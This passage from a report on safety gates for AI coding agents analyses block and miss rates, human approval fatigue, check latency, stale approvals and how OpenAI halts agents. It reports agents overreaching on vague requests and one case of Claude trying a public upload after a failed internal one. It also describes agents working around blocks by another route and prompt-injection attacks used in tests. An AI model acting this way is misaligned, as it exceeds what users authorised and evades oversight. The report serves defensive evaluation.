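How common dangerous actions are varies widely with the type of work. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested five combinations of agent and model without a gate on 2,208 requests for operations work, most of which were vague in some respect. Of the runs where the agents acted, 55.8 to 67.8 per cent touched the wrong target or went further than necessary. When dangerous actions are this common, most of a gate's blocks could be correct, but even a good gate would let many dangerous actions through.

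The number of blocks is weak evidence that a gate is useful, because gates also block harmless actions. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and cites this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But at a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one block. False blocks alone could produce Gusto's figure if its sessions typically contain about that many harmless actions.

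False blocks also accumulate when a gate applies many rules to each action. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that return a probability for each rule. The work was done for Agent Approve, a company developing such a gate. GPT-6 wrote and labelled the test actions, and Claude Opus 5.5 labelled them again without seeing the first labels. With one-sentence definitions of 23 rules, the eight best models detected 85 to 90 per cent of the hazards. Each rule misfired 1.2 to 2.7 per cent of the time, but together the rules interrupted 12 to 32 per cent of harmless actions.

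Clearer rules also helped here. When Beno added examples of what each rule did and didn't cover, a model called Jev 1.14 went from detecting 89.3 per cent of hazards to 98.2 per cent, and from interrupting 30.6 per cent of harmless actions to 4.8 per cent. Many of the test actions were harmless ones deliberately made to look dangerous, such as a trial run of a deletion, so the interruption rate in ordinary work may be lower.

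Gates built from fixed patterns can still block harmless actions. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, report that their gate stopped all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set but also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were legitimate database queries whose use of the word "or" resembled a known attack. The 48 attacks used documented techniques of the kinds the gate's patterns target, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the gate would stop new kinds of attack.

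### What a report of a gate's accuracy should state

Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing a miss rate should describe how they labelled actions, which limits the requests stated, and what information about the targets the gate received. The other evaluations suggest several additions:

- **Where the actions came from, and how many were dangerous.** A rate based on 52 cases needs an interval. Repeated runs of one scenario shouldn't count as separate cases.
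- **Both error rates, for the same version and settings.** A gate that blocks everything has a miss rate of zero. Refusals and timeouts need separate counts.
- **Coverage.** Readers need the miss rate among actions the gate checked and the rate among all consequential actions, including those that skipped it.
- **The unit.** A rate per action, per rule, per task or per session can make the same gate look very different.
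- **The result without the gate.** Otherwise the gate may get credit for attacks that the primary model would have resisted anyway.
- **The expected base rate.** This lets users estimate how many blocks and misses they will see in their own work.
- **The versions and dates.** The report should name both the primary model and the gate's model, and say how much verdicts vary when the gate receives the same action again.

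## When should a gate ask a person, and how well do people decide?

When a gate's check of an action is inconclusive, it can escalate the decision to a person. But asking takes time and attention, and the person may make the wrong decision.

### A rule for asking

The standard rule for when to ask a person comes from a 1970 paper by Chow about classifiers that may decline to answer. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the general form of the rule, which is that a classifier should abstain (for a gate, ask a person) when the expected loss from its best guess exceeds the loss from abstaining.

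Let p be the probability that an action is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous action runs, B the cost of blocking a harmless one, and A the cost of asking. Allowing the action costs pL on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)B, so the gate should ask when

min(pL, (1 − p)B) > A

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder. Losing a folder that someone needs would cost $1,000, blocking a harmless deletion would waste $20 of work, and asking the user would take $2 of their time. If the probability p that someone needs the folder is 1 per cent, allowing the deletion costs $10 on average, blocking it costs $19.80 and asking costs $2, so the gate should ask. With these costs, asking is the cheapest choice whenever p is between 0.2 and 90 per cent.

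That calculation assumes the person always answers correctly. If the person approves a share m of dangerous actions, asking costs A + pmL. At 86 per cent, the average cost of asking about the folder rises from $2 to $10.60, so allowing the deletion without asking would be slightly cheaper. The table shows when asking is still the cheapest choice, assuming the person never refuses a harmless action.

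| Share of dangerous actions the person approves | Probability of danger at which the gate should ask |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.2% to 90% |
| 10% | 0.2% to 15% |
| 40% | 0.3% to 4.3% |
| 86% | 1.4% to 2.0% |
| 95% | Never |

The gate should allow actions below each range and block those above it. The costs are invented, but whatever the costs, it is worth asking a less reliable person about fewer actions.

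### The test with 1,053 paid testers

The 86 per cent in the table is close to what Anthropic measured in a study published in August 2026. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no damage.

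The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), whereas auto mode's classifier blocked 89 per cent. The testers' rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
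|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have stopped only 6 more commands, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. Letting them decide on the 937 commands it blocked would have been much worse, because they approved 800 of them. People might read more carefully if the gate asked rarely and showed why it had flagged the command, but this study didn't test that.

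There were enough testers that chance is a minor concern, and the 95 per cent interval for the 13.6 per cent figure is roughly 12 to 16 per cent. The setting is a bigger concern, because the testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had little to lose from a deleted folder. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read the prompt. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier that reads text to catch. Auto mode did much worse in AmPermBench, where the danger depended on what the user had authorised. Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the testers or for auto mode. It also doesn't say whether the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point, so the drop from 17 to 5 per cent may partly reflect differences between testers.

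Anthropic sells the product, and it published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Still, the gap is too large for these problems to explain easily. The study is good evidence that people who answer many routine prompts will approve commands they should refuse, but the exact rate may not apply to people working on their own systems. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

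### Independent studies of people as reviewers

People did considerably better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Yan compared three ways of deciding which actions could run.

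| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own standing rules allow, forbid or ask | 10.9 | 39.6% |

In the second design, the model escalated all seven unrequested actions, and the participants approved 46 per cent of them. People who had to decide on every action approved 40 per cent, so cutting the prompts from 18 to 10 didn't make people stricter.

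The standing rules covered spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. They then approved 67 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so its result is less certain than the others.

Several differences could explain why Yan's participants stopped about 60 per cent of unrequested actions while Anthropic's testers stopped 14 per cent of dangerous commands. Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, too few to tire them much. The prompts described each action in plain language and gave the amount or recipient. More than a third of the actions were unrequested, far more than in most real work, so refusing was a normal part of the task. But some of the actions were mild. Of the people who decided on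 every action, 88 per cent approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome, and only 21 per cent approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

Software practitioners' own accounts fall between these two results. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. About 48 per cent said they read prompts carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is higher because people were reporting on themselves. But 77 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. If they do, they would catch more dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did.

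Attentive reviewers can still miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing AI agents' work ran tests and inspected outputs, but they didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found far more defects on some than on others. They were judging an agent's work rather than single commands, but a permission prompt can create the same false confidence. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and linked 31 of them to prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

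These studies support Anthropic's view that approval prompts are a weak safeguard, but they differ on how weak. They also suggest that the wording of a prompt matters. A user can judge a prompt that reads "this permanently deletes 340 files, and there is no backup", but may not be able to judge a long shell command.

### What users approve in real work

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. An Anthropic article earlier that year gave 93 per cent. These high approval rates don't prove that users are careless, because most prompts concern harmless actions. If one prompt in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent.

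The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything an agent puts in front of them. The two rates don't measure the same kind of judgement, because users may reject a safe plan when they prefer a different approach. A plan is also easier to assess than a single command, because the user can compare it with the goal.

Asking about plans may therefore be a better use of a person's attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that approval of individual actions is already showing strain. It lists alternatives that include reviewing plans before execution and flagging irreversible actions. However, an approved plan can still lead to unsafe commands. A plan to "remove unused test data" doesn't specify which data the agent will delete, so the gate still has to check the deletion.

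Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had a lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

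These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. Suppose the pipeline flags 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. Users also choose their mode, and may choose manual approval for riskier work. The grader was also a model and could share the classifier's weaknesses. If the classifier wrongly treated a deletion as authorised by the user and allowed it, the grader could make the same mistake and not count the harm.

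The comparison is useful because it covers real work, which the tester study did not. But it is weaker evidence than the tester study, in which people and the classifier judged the same commands.

### How prompts lead users to remove the gate

People who tire of prompts can stop them altogether. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Five per cent allowed every shell command. Another 43 per cent allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost as much. The share of users with such rules was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

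Many users also turned off prompts. Sixty-two per cent had used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 per cent of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. If dangerous actions were spread evenly across sessions, even a perfect reviewer would never see a quarter of them.

Trębacz and colleagues describe the same behaviour among users of OpenAI's Codex, under the heading "Approval friction harms security". Some users switch to the unrestricted Full Access mode, and others write very broad rules, such as allowing every Python command. OpenAI doesn't publish exact figures for either habit, so the two products can't be compared.

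Both companies have a commercial reason to emphasise this problem, since each sells an automated reviewer to solve it. However, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found the same pattern in users' reports. In 80 of its 290 reports of damaged files, the agent's actions had run under automatic approval. Some of these users had accepted the risk because the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, because people don't report sessions where nothing went wrong.

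A strict gate can thus offer less protection than a lenient one. Suppose a strict gate asks about every action, and 60 per cent of users switch it off. If the remaining users catch half of the dangerous actions they are asked about, the gate stops 20 per cent of dangerous actions overall. A lenient gate that catches only 40 per cent stops about twice as many if nearly everyone leaves it on.

### How many questions a person can answer

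An automated reviewer can reduce how often a person is asked for approval. OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions included 720 requests to leave the sandbox, each of which would have interrupted the user in manual mode. With Auto-review, the agent stopped to ask only three times.

| | Questions to the user | Time at 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 720 | 6 hours |
| Auto-review | 3 | 1.5 minutes |

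The 30-second figure is an assumption, but few people would spend six hours reading prompts carefully. The 240-to-1 ratio fits OpenAI's statement that Codex stops for approval roughly 200 times less often with Auto-review.

A person can catch mistakes only in the actions they are asked about. All three questions followed a denial, so the user could not have corrected any mistakes among the reviewer's 713 approvals. A gate could also ask about some of the approvals it is least sure of. At 20 questions per 10,000 actions, this would still take the person only ten minutes.

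Asking a person to review more actions can eventually make a system less safe, according to a simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026). A gate based on a language model chooses which of 125 coding actions to send to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer judges a certain number of actions perfectly, after which accuracy falls by 2 percentage points with each further action, to a minimum of 20 per cent.

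| Actions judged before fatigue starts | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the gate escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Dangerous actions get through when the gate asks a person too rarely, and also when it asks so often that the reviewer tires and approves them. Turan's simulation also suggests that an attacker could exploit this fatigue, and that asking less often makes this harder.

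The finding that there is a best share of actions to escalate depends on how Turan assumed people tire, and nobody has measured how people tire when they review agents' actions. The 125 actions were also unusually hard, and Turan labelled two thirds of them as needing approval or a block. In ordinary work, where dangerous actions are rare, the safest share to escalate could be far lower. The drop from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study supports the idea that people get worse with more prompts, although those testers were never close to perfect.

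If people do tire, each question can make their later answers less accurate, which Chow's rule leaves out. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, train a system that uses the number of cases a person has already handled to decide whether to pass on the next one or let the AI classify it. In one of their settings, the simulated person starts at 90 per cent accuracy, improves to 100 per cent after a short warm-up and then declines towards 70 per cent. Their system was more accurate than earlier methods that assume constant human performance. It classified images rather than agents' actions, but a gate could use the same approach and save its questions for the actions where a person's answer matters most.

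### The San Francisco power cut

During a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sent remote workers too many requests at once. The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and switched off many traffic lights. A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes it also requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and the delays added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

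According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator, the first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual volume and answers took longer. Some cars stood still at intersections while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams.

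*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with 6 on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car held up one ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency cautions that its records can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

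A few people can normally support a large fleet because the cars rarely need help at the same time. In February 2026, about 70 remote workers were on duty for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). But in a power cut, many cars need help at once. Suppose ten workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they handle 20 a minute. If 25 requests arrive each minute, the queue grows by five a minute. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and a new request waits seven and a half minutes before a worker gets to it.

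In terms of the escalation rule, the downside of asking a person grew during the evening, but the cars kept sending requests as if it were still small. Waiting was also a poor fallback, because a car stopped at an intersection blocks everyone behind it. Most of the requests may have been unnecessary, since Waymo says its cars handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that it is now adapting them to a larger fleet. It has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals, so that staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as having a power cut. Cars there then use that information and send fewer requests, so one decision about the region replaces many about single intersections.

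## How much delay does checking add, and what does delay do to safety?

Checking an action takes a few milliseconds if ordinary code applies the rule, seconds if a language model judges the action, and often minutes if a person has to decide. For an AI agent, the delay usually means only that the task finishes later. But a moving machine keeps moving while it waits, and the facts that justified an approval can change before the action runs.

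### From milliseconds to minutes

AEGIS, the gate that compares tool calls with fixed patterns, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds when Yuan and colleagues timed 1,000 calls in a row. Only one call in a hundred took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. The gate ran locally, so one on a distant server would be slower. The agent's language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds per response, so few users would notice the gate's delay.

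A language model judge takes much longer. OpenAI's *prompt injection detection* gives timings for a judge that compares each tool call with the user's request. In one example, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague and the agent also tries to look up the user's bank accounts.

| Judge | Median time | Time exceeded by the slowest 5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.5 s | 2.6 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.7 s | 2.3 s |
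| GPT-5 | 4.0 s | 6.7 s |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.9 s | 9.0 s |

These models are from 2025, and newer ones may be faster. GPT-5-mini was slower than the larger GPT-5, probably because it wrote more reasoning before answering. OpenAI's software runs this judge both before and after each tool call, so each call can be delayed twice.

It is unclear whether the extra seconds improve accuracy. With the false-block rate held to 1 per cent, GPT-5 caught 58 per cent of the bad calls and the other three models caught none. But OpenAI reported that all four caught at least 98 per cent in an earlier version of the test.

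A judge limited to a fixed set of answers is faster because it doesn't have to write anything out. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes a service that picks from such a set up to ten times faster than the same model can through the usual interface. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 推出 Decisions API，与 Jev 正面竞争*, reported that the service took about 150 milliseconds when it launched in September. The software company Datadog uses it to score the risk of commands that agents generate, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

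How long a person takes depends mostly on whether anyone is there to answer. AEGIS suspends the agent while a reviewer decides, and stops waiting after five minutes. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* allows longer waits because the software can store the state of the run and resume the agent from there once someone answers, perhaps the next morning.

Over a long task with 500 checked actions, AEGIS would add about 4 seconds of delay, a judge that takes 150 milliseconds per check would add 75 seconds, and GPT-5 would add about 33 minutes. A person who took 30 seconds per check would add more than four hours.

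### Keeping the slow check for doubtful cases

A gate can avoid most of this delay with two-stage checking, as in Claude Code's auto mode, where only flagged actions get the slow check. If the quick check takes t₁, the slow check takes t₂, and the quick check flags a share f of actions, the average delay is

t₁ + f·t₂

In Anthropic's test, auto mode's first stage flagged 8.5 per cent of ordinary calls. Suppose the quick check takes 0.5 seconds and the slow one, which runs only on flagged calls, takes 6 seconds (both times are invented). The average delay is 0.5 + 0.085 × 6, or about 1 second, compared with 6 seconds for running the slow check on every call. With these times, using both checks is faster on average as long as the quick check flags fewer than about 92 per cent of calls.

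The delay varies between actions, though. More than 90% of actions wait half a second, and the rest wait 6.5 seconds. This variation hardly matters to a programmer, who cares about the total delay.

Speed is also one of Anthropic's reasons for letting edits inside the project skip auto mode's classifier. If only a share c of actions reaches the gate, the average delay per action falls to c(t₁ + f·t₂). In the Codex snapshot, where 7.2 per cent of actions went to the reviewer, a one-second check would have added an average of 0.07 seconds per action. But checking fewer actions lowers coverage unless the skipped actions are harmless.

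OpenAI monitors its research models in a similar way. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of one) and pass suspicious cases to slower automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it covered.

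### Starting work before the verdict

A blocking check finishes before the agent's step starts, while a parallel check runs at the same time. If the step takes 4 seconds and the check takes 1.5, the total is 5.5 seconds with a blocking check and 4 seconds with a parallel one.

OpenAI offers both blocking and parallel checks on a user's request to an agent. It recommends blocking checks when starting the agent before the check finishes would be too expensive or risky, and parallel checks when speed matters more than avoiding wasted work.

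With a parallel check, the agent may act before the verdict arrives. If the agent cancels a customer's order after one second and the check rejects the cancellation half a second later, the order is already cancelled. A parallel check on the action itself may therefore detect a bad action too late to stop it. That may be good enough for reading a public web page or editing a draft, but not for a payment. For some actions, deferring the effect, as Kairos does, saves the time without the risk.

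### What half a second costs a car

The car in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 40 metres to stop. If the gate takes time τ to reach a decision and the car holds its speed meanwhile, the distance it needs becomes

vτ + v²/2a

A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. A half-second safety check adds 10 metres, so the car needs 50. If the designer forgets the delay and has the safety layer start its check 40 metres from a wall, the brakes come on at 30 metres and the car hits the wall at 10 m/s.

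| Time to decide | Distance needed at 20 m/s | Highest safe speed 40 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 m | 20 m/s |
| 0.15 s | 43 m | 19.3 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 50 m | 17.7 m/s |
| 1.5 s | 70 m | 13.9 m/s |
| 6.5 s | 170 m | 5.7 m/s |

A slower gate has to intervene earlier and permit less. Even if it judges each action more accurately, it may be worse for the car because it has to forbid speeds that a faster gate could safely allow.

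The designer also has to plan for the longest possible delay. The two-stage check above takes 1 second on average, but a car that relied on it would have to allow 170 metres to stop, because any check might take 6.5 seconds. Setting a deadline for each check, as in the black-box Simplex design, can limit the delay.

### Approvals that go stale

An agent that edits files can usually wait without harm, but other people and programs may change the files while it waits. Suppose a user approves deleting a folder that nobody needs, and a colleague saves a report there before the deletion runs. The approval was correct when the user gave it, but the deletion would now destroy the report. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use problem.

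One remedy is to cancel the approval if anything has changed, but many changes have no bearing on the action. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured how often such guards block harmless actions. For each of 16 operations on computer infrastructure, such as restarting a job or granting someone a role, they paired changes that made the operation wrong with changes that didn't.

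In one example, an agent is about to promote a snapshot (a saved copy of some data) that has passed validation when the snapshot's record changes. The promotion should be blocked if the snapshot has now failed validation, but not if someone has only updated an audit field. Either change raises the record's version number from 17 to 18, so a guard that compares version numbers blocks the promotion in both cases. A guard that rechecks the conditions for promotion blocks it only if the snapshot has failed validation.

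Zheng and colleagues built the operations in the PostgreSQL database and had a script make each change at the worst moment, just before the write. They tested each method in 3,520 trials, 1,600 of which involved a harmless change.

| Method | Harmless changes that led to a block | Trials that ended in an unsafe write | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 0% | 45.5% | 0.22 ms |
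| Check first, then write separately | 0% | 45.5% | 0.30 ms |
| Write only if nothing in the system has changed | 100% | 0% | 0.13 ms |
| Write only if the record's version is the same | 80% | 0% | 0.10 ms |
| Write only if the conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |

The 45.5 per cent reflects the design of the test, in which five of the eleven scripted conditions made the action wrong. Checking first and then writing separately was no better than not checking at all, because the change always came between the two steps. The last three methods check and write in a single database statement, so no change can come in between.

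Real changes don't always arrive at the worst moment. When changes came at random times, the separate check led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2 per cent of attempts, because the gap between check and write was tiny. With a longer gap, the risk was much higher. In one busy configuration, where agents thought for 0.3 seconds and then wrote without a check, 66 per cent of attempts were unsafe. The share depends on how often the data changes, but an approval that waits several minutes for a person leaves far more time for a change to occur.

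Rechecking the conditions, which otherwise looks like the best of these methods, covers only the conditions that someone wrote down. Zheng and colleagues tried five more hazards that were not on the list, such as an approval that had expired and a file that another job had just started to use. The condition check missed all five in every trial. The two cruder guards stopped three of them because those guards react to any change in the record, including changes that nobody anticipated. The version check may therefore be the better choice for an irreversible action on data that rarely changes.

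The version number also has to come from a reliable source. When the guard used the number the agent had written in its request, 4.9 per cent of decisions led to unsafe writes. The agents, which ran on small open models, sometimes wrote the wrong number, which could match the changed record by chance. When the software recorded the number itself, there were no unsafe writes.

Permission can also be withdrawn before an action runs. In another arrangement, the software asked a separate authorisation service for permission and then wrote to the database. Unsafe writes occurred in 9.1 per cent of the worst-case trials because someone had revoked the permission in between. Gates on AI agents often have this weakness because they are separate from the systems they protect. Many shell commands also provide no way to make the action conditional. A gate can reduce the risk by letting approvals expire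 quickly and checking again just before execution, but some gap remains between the check and the action.

### Slowing and stopping on purpose

Designers can also use delay as a safeguard. A rate limit caps how many actions an agent may take in a given time, whatever those actions are. AEGIS, for example, allows each agent 100 requests a minute. If an agent is deleting records one at a time, a rate limit gives people time to notice while the damage is still small, but it doesn't stop a single command that deletes the whole database.

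A waiting period suits that case better. The gate could hold a mass deletion for ten minutes and notify the user, who can cancel it. This takes less attention than an approval prompt because the user only has to respond to stop the deletion. But it gives no protection if nobody reads the message. Conditions may also change during the ten minutes, so the gate should check again before the deletion runs.

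OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt an agent altogether. The system connects all the company's research jobs in which a model generates output, and it stops a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It also fails closed, so model output stops if Control Room itself goes down.

At AEGIS's limit of 100 actions a minute, an agent could take about 58 more actions in those 35 seconds. The 35 seconds start only when a person or program triggers the job's shutdown. In August, OpenAI said it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, it expected staff to pause the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. If both steps took the full 30 minutes and the shutdown took another 35 seconds, the agent could keep acting for an hour and 35 seconds.

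| Actions per minute | In 35 seconds | In 30 minutes 35 seconds | In 1 hour 35 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 183 | 363 |
| 100 | 58 | 3,058 | 6,058 |
| 600 | 350 | 18,350 | 36,350 |

The rates are illustrative, and OpenAI may now respond faster than it did in August. But when people have to investigate first, most of the exposure comes before the halt order, so halving the 35 seconds would make little difference. Stopping automatically would help much more. According to the 日本時事新聞 news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now does this in one case, stopping a training job without waiting for a person if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet.

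Automatic halts need a low false-alarm rate, because each false alarm interrupts legitimate work and stopping halfway through an operation can cause damage. Stopping a model's output also doesn't necessarily stop a program that the model has already started. For example, a script that deletes files can keep running after the agent that launched it has stopped, unless the system ends that process too.

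## What does an agent do after its action is blocked?

Unless a gate halts the whole session, the agent carries on after a block, and it still has a task to finish. Suppose a user asks an agent to share a report with colleagues, and the gate blocks an attempt to upload it to a public website. The agent could respond in five ways:

- Stop, leaving the report unshared.
- Ask the user where the report should go.
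- Find a safer way, such as saving the report in the team's private folder.
- Repeat the request, with or without changes.
- Try to reach the same harmful result by another route, such as a different public site.

Anthropic describes a similar incident among its own staff. An upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. Users often want an agent to work around ordinary faults like the failed upload, but the danger is that it may treat a denial the same way.

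An agent can sometimes be right to repeat a blocked request. In LeanGuard's example of a shop exchange, the agent responds to the block by asking the customer to confirm. It then proposes the exchange again, and the gate allows it.

### Why recorded actions can't show the response

A recording of an agent working without a gate contains no blocks, so it can't show how the agent would respond to one. Ray's two systems, A and B, show how much this can matter, because they behave identically until a gate blocks something. In both, an agent proposes two actions, and the first is dangerous with probability q. The second is always harmless in A, but in B it is dangerous with probability r if the gate blocks the first, and harmless otherwise.

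The judge gives every action the same score, so a gate that must let nothing dangerous through has to block the first action every time. In A it can then allow the second action, but in B it has to block that one as well. The expected number of harmless actions it blocks is

A: 1 − q

B: (1 − q) + (1 − r)

If q is 0.2 and r is 0.5, the gate blocks 0.8 harmless actions per task in A and 1.3 in B.

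The agent's response also affects when a gate should block. Under Ray's rule, the gate should block an action if

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Here p is the probability that the action is dangerous, λ is the loss from the harm, and w is the loss from blocking a harmless action. Γ is the expected loss over the rest of the task after a block, minus the expected loss after an approval. Γ is zero if the block doesn't affect the rest of the task.

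In the earlier folder-deletion example, the harm cost $1,000 and a needless block cost $20. With a 3 per cent chance that someone needs the folder, the left side is $30 − $19.40, or $10.60, so the gate should normally block the deletion. But if the agent tends to respond to blocks by doing something worse, and this adds more than $10.60 to the expected cost of blocking, allowing the deletion is cheaper.

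A gate can also lower the cost of intervening by using the history of what has happened so far. Ray modelled an agent that may try again after a block, and calculated the lowest cost that keeps the risk of harm to 5 per cent. It was 1.14 for a gate with one fixed threshold, 0.86 for a gate that could also adjust to the current step, and 0.55 for a gate that used the full history.

### Running the agent with the gate switched on

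A closed-loop test avoids the problem by running the agent on the same tasks with and without the gate. Ray did this with a small agent, a 7-billion-parameter model, on tasks that included text planted to divert it.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks in 949 runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lenient | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Strict | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict gate prevented most of the attacks, but the agent completed about 70 fewer tasks. The lenient gate reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly, but the drop from 45 attacks to 30 could be due to chance.

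Ray also compared results on 389 individual tasks that the agent attempted both with and without each gate. For the strict gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was off and 5 succeeded only when it was on. For the lenient gate, the figures were 29 and 22, so the result changed on 51 tasks even though the net effect was just 7 fewer successful attacks.

Ray treats the attacks that succeeded with a gate but not without one as proof that blocking changed what the agent did next. Some may be due to chance, because an agent can behave differently in two runs of the same task. Repeating the ungated runs would show how much of the difference is chance, which could be a large part for the lenient gate.

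### When a gate raises or lowers task success

A gate takes options away from an agent, so the agent may complete fewer tasks. Sankar and colleagues found a small drop in task completion when they tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The models worked on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company.

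| Gate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 72.7% |
| Blocks and explains which rule the action broke | 70.9% |
| Blocks and says only that the action did not run | 68.9% |

The loss with bare denials is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The smaller loss with explained denials could be due to chance (p = 0.21), and so could the difference between the two kinds of denial (p = 0.13).

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that gates raised task success on the airline tasks from the same benchmark. GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, completed 42.0 per cent of tasks with four gates written in ordinary code and 29.6 per cent without them. The gain was almost the same in a second experiment with three times as many runs.

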